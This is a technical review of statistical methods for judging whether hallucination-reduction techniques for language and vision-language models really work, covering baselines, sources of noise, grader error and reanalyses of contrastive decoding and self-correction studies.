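Across four models, the warnings raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1% when the researchers deliberately corrupted tool outputs. To test whether the timing mattered, they had the software detect the error as usual but delay the warning, attaching it to the next output that passed its checks.

Two models each attempted 57 new tasks under each condition. They completed 33 of 114 attempts with a correctly timed warning, 32 with a delayed warning and 26 with no warning. The difference between correct and delayed timing was 0.9 percentage points (95% interval −4.4 to 6.1). Panthi and Abdelfattah estimate that the test could reliably detect only a difference of about 18 points or more, so they don't conclude that timing is irrelevant. The interval is narrower than expected from that estimate because the two timings gave different results on only 11 of the 114 attempts.

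In a further control, the agents completed 43 of 114 attempts when every tool output carried a warning with the list of alternative tools, but only 30 when the warning came without the list. The baseline was 29. The list was therefore the useful part of the warning, at least in these tests.

One of the models completed 12 of the 57 tasks without warnings in the first study and 17 of the same 57 in the second. With a warning on every output, it completed 20 in the first study and 19 in the second. The apparent benefit of constant warnings therefore fell from 14.0 percentage points to 3.5, mostly because the unchanged model did better without warnings the second time. With so few tasks, that improvement could easily be due to chance.

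Hu and colleagues ran a control of this kind in a hallucination study. Their method, HALMES, uses a detector to switch contrastive decoding on for about 70% of tokens. Its advantage might come from using contrastive decoding less often, regardless of which tokens the detector picks, so they compared it with versions that switched contrastive decoding on for a random 70% of tokens or for seven of every ten tokens in a repeating cycle.

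| | Share of mentioned objects not in the image | Share of captions with at least one such object |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 14.5% | 37.0% |
| Contrastive decoding on every token | 13.1% | 36.4% |
| On a random 70% of tokens | 14.6% | 36.9% |
| On 7 of every 10 tokens | 14.7% | 36.5% |
| HALMES | 12.3% | 32.4% |

HALMES did better than both controls, so using contrastive decoding less often doesn't explain its lead. Its captions also mentioned a larger share of the objects in the images, so the improvement didn't come merely from saying less. The controls match how often HALMES acts, but not when in the caption it tends to act. A stricter control would reuse the pattern of switches from a different image.

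The test used 100 images and averaged the results of five contrastive decoding methods. The share of affected captions differed by 4.5 points between HALMES and random switching. If captions vary between runs as much as answers on the example benchmark do, that difference has a standard error of about 2.2 points, which makes the advantage promising but not certain. A second run of ordinary decoding on the same images would measure the noise directly.

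### Matching the number of answers

A method that draws several answers needs a baseline that draws the same number of answers from the unchanged model. Verma used such a baseline, comparing feedback with plain retries.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) made an influential early comparison of this kind in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They compared debate, in which several copies of a model read and criticise each other's answers, with a simple majority vote over separate answers. The table gives the accuracy of an old version of GPT-3.5 on 1,319 school mathematics problems.

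| Answers drawn per problem | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.7% (no vote) | – |
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

Nine-answer debate scores 6.3 points higher than a single answer but 5.2 points lower than a vote over nine answers. The copies' criticism of each other therefore added no benefit beyond what drawing more answers would have given. The model is long out of date, so this result is weak evidence about debate between current models, but a fair test still needs a baseline that uses the same number of answers.

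The baseline also needs instructions as good as those given to the method being tested. On a writing task with set requirements, Huang and colleagues found that self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the correction prompt described the task more fully than the original prompt. When they put the fuller description in the original prompt, a single answer scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

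Two methods can produce the same number of answers at very different costs. Panthi and Abdelfattah also tested a method in which a second model reviews each action before the agent takes it. The agents completed 29 of 160 attempts with no help, 35 with the reviewer and 53 with the warnings. The reviewer increased the cost from $1.85 to $11.09, enough to run the original agent about six times, while the warnings added $0.13. When costs differ this much, a researcher should state whether the baseline was given the same number of answers as the method being tested or the same budget.

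Majority voting is a strong baseline only when the correct answer is the most common one. On the example benchmark, if false answers to a question always agree, a vote over nine answers lowers the hallucination rate only from 35.5% to 35.0%. The vote removes nearly all errors on the easy questions but adds some on the hard ones, and on the uncertain questions it is still wrong about half the time. Voting works better if the false answers differ, as DeepSeek's invented birthdays did, because the correct answer can then win with less than half of the votes.

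### Self-correction in recent studies

More recent work suggests that self-correction can help on suitable tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models without outside feedback. The largest gains came on a logic task in which the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula, where solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's score on this task rose from 75.6% to 93.6%.

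On the logic task, revision did much more than a second draw would. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected its answers to 17.9% of the questions and made no correct answers wrong, whereas a plain re-run would on average have produced equal numbers of each change. On expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the same model corrected its answers to 11.0% of the questions and changed correct answers to wrong ones on 8.5%. It had answered only 11.0% correctly the first time, so it lost about three-quarters of its correct answers in revision. The net gain of 2.5 points was not statistically significant, and a nearly random new answer could produce a similar pattern.

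Stav and colleagues compared self-correction with a single first answer at temperature zero, although revision took one or two extra model calls. They left a comparison with sampling and voting to future work. On the logic task, a fair baseline could be to sample two answers and have the model check which one satisfies the formula. That would show whether revising a failed solution is better than trying another.

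Zhang tested revision with 29 open-weight models on reading, mathematics and causal reasoning, though not every model completed every test. Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on the reading test, 10 of 28 on mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. On the mathematics test, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 17.4% to 43.0%, correcting 381 wrong answers and spoiling 44 right ones. Resampling alone can't produce such a lopsided result. But 17.4% is a very low starting point, since Huang and colleagues measured 62% for the older Llama 2 on a sample from the same test. Part of the gain may come from making up for a poor first prompt or fixing badly formatted answers.

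Another model in Zhang's study, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, corrected 27 wrong answers and changed 31 right ones to wrong on the same 1,319 problems. It sampled at temperature 0.6, so a plain re-run could easily produce those numbers. The net change of −0.3 points is too small to show that revision did harm. Zhang's confidence intervals also leave out the variation from generating the answers again.

A method that chooses which answers to revise also needs to be compared with revising every answer. Zhang trained software to decide, from the first answer, whether a revision was likely to help. For Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, selective revision reached 43.6%, which is 26 points above the first answers but only 0.6 points above revising everything, so nearly all of the gain came from the revision itself. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading test, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%,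 while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. Zhang describes the selective results as exploratory because it isn't clear that every evaluation was independent of the data used to train the software.

### When the selector is also the grader

Best-of-N methods draw N answers and use a selector to choose one. If the selector uses the answer key, it returns a false answer only when all N are false. On the example benchmark, choosing from four answers this way would lower the hallucination rate from 35.5% to 15.0% without any change to the model. The measured rate is accurate, but users without the answer key could not achieve it.

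Huang and colleagues found this problem in earlier studies of self-correction. Researchers in those studies had used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising, so a correct answer could never turn into a wrong one. With the key, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3% on the mathematics problems and from 75.8% to 89.7% on a test of common sense. When the model judged its own answers, two rounds of revision lowered its accuracy to 74.7% and 41.8%, respectively.

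A selector that makes mistakes creates a different bias if it also grades the final answers. Suppose a grader marks every clean answer correctly but misses 20% of hallucinations, and always gives the same text the same mark. The method draws four answers and keeps one that the grader marked clean, or a random one if it marked none clean. This favours the hallucinations that the grader misses. The table shows the results on the example benchmark.

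| | True hallucination rate | According to the grader that selected the answer | According to a separate grader with the same error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 35.5% | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Best of four | 20.9% | 6.1% | 16.7% |

Selection lowers the true hallucination rate by 41%, but the grader used for selection measures a 78% drop. A second grader whose errors are independent of the first's gives the correct relative reduction, although it underestimates both rates. Two graders built on similar models may miss the same hallucinations, which would bring back part of the bias.

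Sampling four answers from the baseline and using the same selector makes the comparison fairer, but the grader will still underestimate how often both systems hallucinate. It could also favour a method that makes false answers sound more convincing. Only a grader that wasn't used to select the answers can detect this.

HALMES has a milder version of the problem. Its detector learned from hallucinations that the CHAIR measure identified, and CHAIR also provides one of the main scores, though on different images, so the detector could have learned some of CHAIR's mistakes. On MMHal-Bench, which GPT-4o grades, HALMES lowered the hallucination rate in 8 of 10 combinations of model and decoding method, so its improvement doesn't seem to depend entirely on CHAIR.

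## Which source of noise is largest: answers, questions or graders

Researchers disagree about which source of noise is largest. Wang finds that random variation in the answers usually contributes the most noise to comparisons between two models. In *VANTAGE-Bench*, Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues (2026) call the choice of questions the dominant source of uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* analyses a safety test in which most of the uncertainty comes from the graders.

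The largest source of noise determines whether a researcher should spend money on more answers per question, more questions or better grading. Collecting more answers or questions will not correct a mistake that the grader makes every time.

### The case for answers

Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests with right and wrong answers, always pairing the scores question by question. On MATH500, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half of that from the answers. The gap was wider between two training runs that started from the same model, whose question noise on SWE-bench Verified was about a sixth of their answer noise. At that ratio, averaging 36 answers per question would let a test detect effects about a quarter as large as it could with one answer per question.

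The gains are smaller but still substantial on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For a model that solves half of the problems, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs a difference of about 11 points to reach significance. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

According to Wang, the same questions are hard for models trained on similar data, so pairing removes most of the question noise. Pairing should help even more in a mitigation trial, because the same model usually answers in both conditions. However, Wang's data contain no hallucination tests, and a method such as retrieval would add question noise if its effect varied widely between questions.

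Wang also offers a rule of thumb for reading papers that report little detail. With one answer per question, the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single score, √(r(1 − r)/N). Both standard errors are 3.4 points in the example benchmark of 200 questions. The rule works less well on multiple-choice tests when the models are close to guessing.

### The case for questions

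*VANTAGE-Bench* tests how well models interpret images and video from places such as warehouses and roads. Bhat and colleagues used greedy decoding and ran one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, with three seeds on five tasks. They also bootstrapped over questions to get 95% intervals. Dividing the half-width of each interval by 1.96 gives a standard error to compare with the variation between seeds.

| Task | Scored items | Standard deviation across seeds | Standard error from the choice of items |
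|---|---|---|---|
| Checking whether an event happened | 163 | 0.31 points | 3.9 points |
| Answering questions about a video | 1,195 | 0.09 points | 1.4 points |
| Pointing to an object | 1,005 | 0.42 points | 1.5 points |
| Describing and timing events | 104 | 0.32 points | 1.2 points |
| Tracking an object | 200 | 0.40 points | 1.5 points |

The choice of questions contributes about 4 to 15 times as much noise as the seed. But greedy decoding makes this result likely, because it turns answer noise into question noise. Wang's CRUXEval results at low temperature also showed this effect.

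Chance can therefore strongly affect a comparison even when scores vary little between seeds. Suppose that, with greedy decoding on the example benchmark, a new instruction has no useful effect but gives the model a new, even chance of getting each of the 60 uncertain questions right. About 30 marks would change, and the difference between the two conditions would have a standard error of 2.7 points, even though re-running either condition would give exactly the same score each time.

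Seed deviations may not always be as small as those in *VANTAGE-Bench*. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which differences in computing infrastructure produced standard deviations of up to nine points at temperature zero.

The intervals in *VANTAGE-Bench* also describe single scores. Bhat and colleagues recommend using them to judge whether two models differ, but requiring that the intervals don't overlap is too strict when both models answered the same questions.

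### Both results in one set of data

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DecoyCount*, asked six models to count objects in 1,586 misleading images, such as six bottles in packaging marked "24". They ran each model with sampling, three times for each of three kinds of question. The standard deviation between runs averaged 0.70 points, so a gap between two single runs has to exceed about 1.93 points (1.96 × √2 × the unrounded standard deviation) to be larger than answer noise would normally produce. On a test of 200 questions, the same noise per question would give a standard deviation of about 2.0 points, close to the 2.4 points of the example benchmark.

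GPT-6 Astra counted correctly in 43.1% of cases, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points between runs. A single score of 43.1% on 1,586 images has a total standard error of 1.2 points. The choice of images alone would give a standard error of about 1.1 points, so questions add more uncertainty to this score than answers do. But if the same model runs twice on the same images, their difficulty cancels, and the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 0.9 points, all of it from the answers. The conclusions of Wang and of Bhat and colleagues could therefore both hold for this model.

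The 1.93-point threshold applies only to these images. A gap of 2.5 points between two models would probably reappear if they counted the same objects again, but it might not on a new set of images. Wang accepts that accounting for answer noise is enough when the questions themselves are the target, as in a driving test with a published list of questions. Most papers on hallucination claim that a method works in general, so they need to account for question noise too.

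Leaving out a source of noise can make models appear to differ when they don't. The published intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks for agents, are based only on repeated runs of the same tasks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* reanalysed the leaderboard and found that these intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Wider intervals that also accounted for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agent separated none.

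A run-to-run threshold from one test is also a poor guide to the threshold for another. In *DecoyCount*, the standard deviations for single models and question types ranged from 0.04 to 1.26 points, although each is a rough estimate from three runs. Noise can differ widely even between two measures from the same experiment. In Liu's negotiation tests, the choice of seeds barely affected the main success rate but changed one model's obedience to hidden instructions by about 10 points.

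### The case for graders

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* uses a framework called total evaluation error, which treats each score as a sum of separate effects, including those of the question, the prompt wording, the grader, and combinations such as a grader's particular reaction to one answer. A small pilot that varies all of these factors shows how much each effect contributes to the uncertainty of the average score.

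The safety test used 141 answers from four models, and three language models graded each answer. Differences in the graders' overall strictness made up 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Disagreements about particular answers added 16.7%, and differences in how the wording of the instructions affected each grader added 12.4%. Variation between repeated gradings by the same grader under the same conditions added less than 0.5%.

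In this test and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the real uncertainty was two to three times as large as a typical paper would report.

When a study uses a single grader and prompt, more data can make its confidence intervals less reliable, because they narrow around that grader's result rather than the average over all graders. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, such intervals had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons. With 2,000, a nominal 95% interval contained the average over all the graders and prompts only 78% of the time.

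Using several graders reduces noise more than asking one grader repeatedly. In the safety test, three graders, each given three versions of the instructions, would roughly halve the standard error but require nine times as many grader calls. Adding two more versions and running every combination eight times would require 120 times as many calls as the original setup and reduce the error by only another 5%.

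These percentages describe a single average score, so they don't apply directly to a mitigation trial, which compares two. A grader that is equally strict with the baseline and the method affects both scores, so the trial depends on whether the grader treats the method's answers differently from the baseline's. The framework doesn't yet measure that. The percentages also depend on the type of test. On MMLU, which is graded with an answer key, most of the variance came from the questions. Kaplan used a model to grade answers about alignment and found that the answers varied more than the grading.

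### Consistent graders can be wrong

A grader that gives an answer the same mark every time can still be wrong, and only a comparison with better judgements will reveal the error. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* made such a comparison. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease, and a cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked each claim against European guidelines. The researchers then examined all 606 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had flagged as false, and a clinician confirmed the hallucinations.

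Only 284 of the flagged claims were hallucinations. The checker flagged another 235 by mistake, and the remaining 87 agreed with another medical source or a different version of the guideline. Between 45% and 51% of the checker's flags were correct, depending on how it searched the guidelines.

The checker also missed hallucinations, so we can't conclude that the true hallucination rate was half the measured one. A clinician who reviewed 100 accepted claims, without seeing the checker's verdicts, found 5 errors. After adjusting for how they had picked those claims, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of all 14,274 accepted claims were wrong, or about 450. Adding these to the 284 gives a hallucination rate of about 4.9% across the flagged and accepted claims. The checker had flagged 4.1%, so its two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled out. The estimate is rough, since the interval for the missed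 errors allows a true rate from 2.5% to 8.4%.

The low agreement between the checker's three runs, mentioned earlier, is partly answer noise, because each run also generated new answers.

A second grader doesn't necessarily fix the first one's mistakes. When GPT-5.4 re-examined the flagged claims with the same passages, it repeated 113 of the checker's 235 errors.

### Correcting a rate for grader error

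If a researcher knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake, the hallucination rate can be corrected. Sensitivity is the share of hallucinations that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of clean answers that it passes. For a true hallucination rate r, the grader will on average report:

measured rate = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

The first term counts the hallucinations it catches, and the second counts its false alarms. Solving for r gives:

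r = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends this 1978 correction for tests graded by a language model. The paper estimates the grader's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, which contains answers that both people and the grader have marked.

Suppose the grader on the example benchmark has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The true rate is 35.5%, so the measured rate is 0.80 × 35.5% + 0.05 × 64.5% = 31.6%. The correction recovers the true rate: (0.316 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 35.5%.

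Correcting the rate makes it less precise. With 200 test answers and a calibration set of 100 hallucinated and 100 clean answers, the standard error rises from 3.3 points to 5.1. Dividing by 0.75 magnifies the original noise, and the estimates of sensitivity and specificity add more. If people had graded the 200 test answers, the standard error would have been 3.4 points and the rate would have needed no correction.

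The correction therefore helps mainly when the test is much larger than the calibration set and the grader is accurate. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven language models graded Chatbot Arena accurately enough. Even with unlimited answers for the model to grade, using the human marks directly would have given a more precise estimate. On AlpacaEval, which is easier to grade, even the older GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

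### When grader error cancels in a comparison

Subtracting the measured rates of two conditions removes part of the error. If sensitivity and specificity are the same for both, the false alarms cancel and leave:

measured reduction = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true reduction

With the grader above, a true reduction of 6 points would appear as 4.5. The estimated size of the effect therefore needs correction, but a significance test does not, because a method with no effect still has an expected difference of zero. A poor grader can hide most of a true reduction. The cardiology figures imply a sensitivity of roughly 39% and a specificity of 98%, so such a checker would show little more than a third of it.

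If the method changes how often the grader makes mistakes, the error no longer cancels. Suppose a prompt makes the model write more confidently without changing its facts, and the grader's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%. The true rate stays at 35.5%, but the measured rate falls from 31.6% to 28.1%, a false reduction of 3.6 points.

Collecting more answers per question makes this mistake more likely to appear statistically significant. With one answer per question, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.9 points, and roughly 14% of trials would report a significant reduction. With ten, the standard error would fall to 1.3 points, and about 80% of trials would report one. These figures assume that the grader's errors on different answers are independent. Another grader might err in the opposite direction, so two graders can disagree about whether the method helped.

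Lee and colleagues' correction can handle this if the calibration set represents both conditions. It works even when the two conditions have different hallucination rates, unlike some other methods, including standard prediction-powered inference. That method adds the grader's average error on the calibration set to the measured rate. But Lee and colleagues' correction assumes that the grader is as accurate on true answers, and on false ones, in the test as in the calibration set. They note that length and style can affect the marks. If the calibration set came only from baseline answers, it would miss the change in sensitivity, and the correction would leave the false reduction in place.

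### Prompt wording

Prompt wording can change a score more than the other sources of noise do, or hardly at all. On *DecoyCount*, Zhang and colleagues changed "are there" to "are visible" in every question, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy rose by 6.7 points, more than three times the gap that answer noise normally explains. The new wording corrected 246 answers but made 135 previously correct answers wrong. It raised accuracy by almost 20 points on images with misleading printed numbers but lowered it by 6 points on images where the model tended to estimate instead of counting.

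On MMLU, four versions of the instructions gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A fifth version didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off. If the cut-off responses had counted as wrong, the share due to wording would have risen to 70%. An estimate of prompt noise therefore depends on which wordings the researcher considers reasonable.

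*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh et al.) treats a correct answer that depends on the question's wording as a matter of chance. This suits a claim about all the ways people might phrase the question, but a company that always uses one fixed prompt can ignore noise from wording.

Prompt-based mitigation methods are harder to judge because they work by changing the wording of the prompt. Testing several versions of the same instruction would show whether the idea behind it works or one phrasing just happened to work.

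### Which source dominates in a mitigation trial

In a typical trial, the same model answers the same questions by sampling, with and without the method, and the same grader marks both sets of answers. The table shows how large each source of error would be on the example benchmark. The first two rows are standard errors, and the third is a bias.

| | 200 questions, one answer each | 200 questions, ten answers each | 800 questions, ten answers each |
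|---|---|---|---|
| Answer noise, for a method with no effect | 3.4 points | 1.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Question noise, for an instruction that fixes half of the uncertain questions and breaks the rest | 1.9 points | 1.9 points | 1.0 point |
| False reduction when grader sensitivity falls from 80% to 70% | 3.6 points | 3.6 points | 3.6 points |

Wang's results suggest that answer noise is larger than question noise when each question is answered once. With ten answers per question, question noise can be larger, and more repeats would waste money. The grader's bias is as large as the answer noise from a single answer per question, and it stays the same as answers are added. Once a trial has several answers per question, having people grade a sample of answers from both conditions may therefore be more useful than enlarging the test.

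## Do published reductions survive stricter tests

DoLa, inference-time intervention and visual contrastive decoding are well-known methods for reducing hallucination. According to Sun, DoLa raised LLaMA-7B's TruthfulQA score by 12 points from about 25%, and inference-time intervention, a steering method, raised Alpaca's by 32.6 points from 32.5%. Visual contrastive decoding, which is for models that answer questions about images, reached 87.7% accuracy on one part of POPE, against 84.9% for ordinary sampling, according to *Self-Introspective Decoding* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2024).

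The two TruthfulQA gains are much too large to be random variation in the models' answers. With 817 questions, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and even the smaller gain is about seven times that.

Both gains come from older models that had received little or no training after pretraining. Newer models start much higher, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct scoring 61% and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scoring 76% without any intervention. Sun asks whether the methods still help such models and whether the usual tests can show it, but doesn't dispute the original gains.

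### Six controls

Sun tested 15 methods on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The methods include simple changes to the sampling settings, published decoding methods such as DoLa, small trained networks that adjust token probabilities, and prompts that make the model reason or review its answer. The main score is the share of TruthfulQA answers that are both true and informative.

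The table follows one of the trained networks, an adapter called TRACE-LD, through the six controls.

| Control | How it was applied | Result for the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Training data from elsewhere | 512 questions from another test, HaluEval, with no TruthfulQA questions | Gain falls from 7.5 points to 1.0 |
| Several graders | Two grading models and three versions of the grading prompt | Between +1.0 and −21.0 points |
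| Simple baselines | A range of temperatures, or dropping improbable tokens before the draw | Temperature 0.3 gains 2.0 points, the adapter 1.0 |
| Length and refusals | Separate scores for answers of matched length and for answers that aren't refusals | +0.5 and −2.2 points |
| Bootstrap intervals | 10,000 redraws of the questions | −2.0 points on all 817 questions (−4.9 to 1.1) |
| Several seeds | Three evaluation runs | Scores vary by ±1.3 points |

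The study's most striking result is the fall from +7.5 to −2.0. The table below gives results on the full benchmark, where an answer counts as improved if it becomes both true and informative.

| | Score | Change from greedy (95% interval) | Answers improved | Answers made worse | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 61.1% | – | – | – | – |
| Temperature 0.3 | 62.1% | +1.0 (−1.6 to 3.5) | 61 | 53 | 0.49 |
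| Adapter | 59.1% | −2.0 (−4.9 to 1.1) | 72 | 88 | 0.23 |
| Self-critique | 64.1% | +3.1 (0.5 to 5.6) | 68 | 43 | 0.02 |

Changing only the temperature altered 114 marks, slightly more than self-critique did. Self-critique is the only method in the table with a significant gain, because its changes were more often improvements. The adapter altered 160 marks, with slightly more losses than gains, which is roughly what arbitrary changes to the text might produce. Sun's analysis of the adapter's output supports that reading, since the adapter changed 15.3% of the tokens, spread evenly through the answers, and more than half of the changed tokens were function words such as "the" and "of".

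The test could miss small effects. Its minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference it would detect 80% of the time, was 4.8 points. Sun gives this figure for 817 questions in one place and for 200 in another. It fits 817 questions, since the same calculation for 200 gives nearly 10 points.

### What noise can and cannot explain

The adapter's change from +1.0 to −2.0 points could easily be noise. The first figure comes from only 100 questions, and if the adapter altered marks on those questions as often as on the full benchmark, that figure's standard error was about 4.4 points.

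The same uncertainty applies to the published methods, which Sun ran on 100 questions. DoLa's best setting scored 1 point below greedy decoding, with a likely 95% interval of roughly −10 to +8. This is evidence against a 12-point gain on this model, but it doesn't exclude a useful gain of perhaps 5 points. The adapter was the only method of this kind in the full-benchmark comparison, so the general conclusion that such methods don't help newer models is less certain than it sounds.

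Noise doesn't easily explain why the gain from self-critique shrank from 12.0 points on 100 questions and 12.5 on 200 to 3.1 on 817. The net improvement was 25 answers on both the 200 questions and the full 817. If the marks on the 200 carried over to the full test, the other 617 questions showed no net improvement. The standard error for 200 questions should be about 2.6 points, so the gains on 200 and 817 questions are more than three standard errors apart. Perhaps the 200 questions weren't a random selection, or the prompt or grading changed between the tests.

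The contamination results are even harder to reconcile. Sun attributes the adapter's original 7.5-point gain to training on questions that made up 27% of the test. But in a separate experiment, training with no overlap gave gains of 1.0 and 1.5 points, 5% overlap gave no change, and 27% overlap gave a loss of 1.5 points. All of that experiment's results are close enough to zero to be noise. Contamination is a serious risk, but these figures don't establish the sixfold inflation that Sun reports.

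The adapter's measured effect depended on the grader. With its default prompt, Llama-3.3-70B scored the adapter 1 point above greedy decoding, but with a more detailed prompt it scored the adapter 3 points below. The detailed prompt also raised greedy decoding's own score from 59% to 83%. Qwen-235B scored the adapter 21 points below greedy decoding. Answer noise can't explain these differences, because the graders scored the same answers. Without human marks, there is no way to tell which grader was most accurate.

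A model can also appear more accurate because it answers more cautiously. On 100 questions, a text version of contrastive decoding raised the share of true answers from 66% to 93%. By this measure the hallucination rate fell from 34% to 7%, a drop too large to be chance. But informative answers fell from 69% to 61%, and answers that were both true and informative fell from 59% to 57%. Stronger settings made the model even less informative. At the weakest setting, however, 66% of answers were both true and informative, which is in tension with Sun's claim that no such method beat sampling at temperature 0.3.

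The study ends with a checklist for anyone who claims to have improved truthfulness:

1. Report how much of the test overlaps with the training data.
2. Use graders from more than one family of models.
3. Try at least two grading prompts on identical answers.
4. Beat simple changes to temperature and top-p (the setting that drops improbable tokens) under matched conditions.
5. Report separate results for answers of matched length and for answers that aren't refusals.
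6. Give paired bootstrap intervals from at least 1,000 redraws.
7. Run at least three seeds.

The checklist doesn't require the baseline to generate as many answers as the method. That matters for self-critique, which uses two passes while greedy decoding uses one. The checklist doesn't require human grading either, although the 21-point loss shows how much can depend on the grader.

Sun worked alone and had to reimplement DoLa and inference-time intervention because the official code doesn't support Llama 3. A mistake in either reimplementation could make that method look worse than it is.

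### How a filter removes randomness

Contrastive decoding for images runs the model twice at each step, once normally and once with something distorted. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction, and self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the parts of the image that the model considers least important. The distorted run is supposed to favour hallucinated objects, so the method subtracts its token scores:

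adjusted score = (1 + α) × normal score − α × distorted score

The strength α is usually 1. Subtraction can raise the score of an absurd token, so these methods add a filter called the adaptive plausibility constraint. It keeps a token only if:

P(token) ≥ β × P(most probable token)

Both probabilities come from the normal run, and β is usually 0.1. The filter was meant only as a safeguard, but it also makes sampling less random.

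*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) illustrates this with a model asked whether an image contains a cell phone. The model gives the correct answer, "No", a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%, so ordinary sampling will be wrong 8.8% of the time. The filter multiplies 91.2% by 0.1 to get a threshold of 9.12%, and discards "Yes" for falling below it. The model now always answers "No", as it would with greedy decoding, and the distorted image does not affect the result.

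With two possible answers, the filter removes the less likely one whenever its probability is below about 9.1%. This also removes the occasional correct answer on questions the model usually gets wrong. Overall accuracy still rises because the model is right more often than wrong when it is this confident.

### What a greedy baseline changes

The table gives the accuracy Yin and colleagues measured for LLaVA-1.5-7B on two parts of POPE, with sampled and greedy baselines. COCO and GQA are image collections. The random questions are about absent objects picked at random, and the adversarial ones are about absent objects that often appear with those in the image.

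| | COCO, random | GQA, adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 83.6% | 75.1% |
| Sampling with the filter alone | 85.4% | 76.3% |
| Sampling with VCD | 87.8% | 76.4% |
| Greedy decoding | 87.1% | 80.9% |
| Greedy decoding with VCD | 88.6% | 78.0% |

VCD gains 4.2 points over ordinary sampling on the COCO questions and 1.3 on the GQA questions. When both sides use greedy decoding, VCD gains 1.5 points on COCO and loses 2.9 on GQA. On GQA, sampling with VCD is 4.5 points worse than greedy decoding with no mitigation.

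Yin and colleagues say that the filter accounts for nearly all of the gain from contrastive decoding, but their own COCO results support this only for some methods. It seems true for ICD, since the filter alone produces the same 85.4% accuracy. For VCD, the filter accounts for 1.8 points of the 4.2-point gain.

They attribute the rest to a tendency to say "Yes". Half of the correct answers in POPE are "Yes", but on the COCO questions the unmodified model answered "Yes" only 39.2% of the time with greedy decoding. VCD raised this to 46.4%, which happened to correct many wrong "No" answers. A crude rule that turned every close decision into a "Yes" reached 89.6% accuracy, one point higher than VCD. On the GQA questions the model already said "Yes" too often, and VCD made this worse.

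Huo and colleagues, who developed SID, had published similar evidence a year earlier. In their tests on the random COCO questions, VCD beat ordinary sampling with the filter on but scored 83.3% with it off, 1.6 points below ordinary sampling. VCD and ICD also scored about a point below greedy decoding. But SID beat ordinary sampling by 2.3 points without the filter, and on the adversarial questions it raised greedy accuracy from 79.3% to 83.3%.

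That last result is the strongest evidence for SID, but it depends on the baseline. Yin and colleagues tested the same model on the same part of the benchmark and measured 82.3% for SID and 83.6% for greedy decoding. The two teams' scores differ by only 1 point for SID but by 4.3 points for the unchanged model. Three repeats by Huo and colleagues varied by about 0.05 points, so sampling noise doesn't explain the difference between the teams. They must have set up the test differently, for example in the wording of the prompt.

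*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, July 2026) extended the comparison to image captions and newer models. The researchers had three models describe 500 images. The table shows the share of captions that mentioned at least one object not in the image.

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
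| Ordinary sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the filter alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Differences in this table have standard errors of about 2 points, so SID, the filter and greedy decoding are too close to rank on LLaVA. On Qwen, greedy decoding beats VCD by 6 points, which is hard to attribute to chance. VCD includes the filter but did worse than the filter alone on all three models, so the subtraction seems to have cancelled some of the filter's benefit.

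Bendre and colleagues also replaced VCD's subtraction with random numbers of similar size. With this change, 51.4% of LLaVA's captions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 57.2% under VCD. In a separate analysis of POPE questions, VCD pushed 96.5% of LLaVA's false "Yes" answers further towards "Yes".

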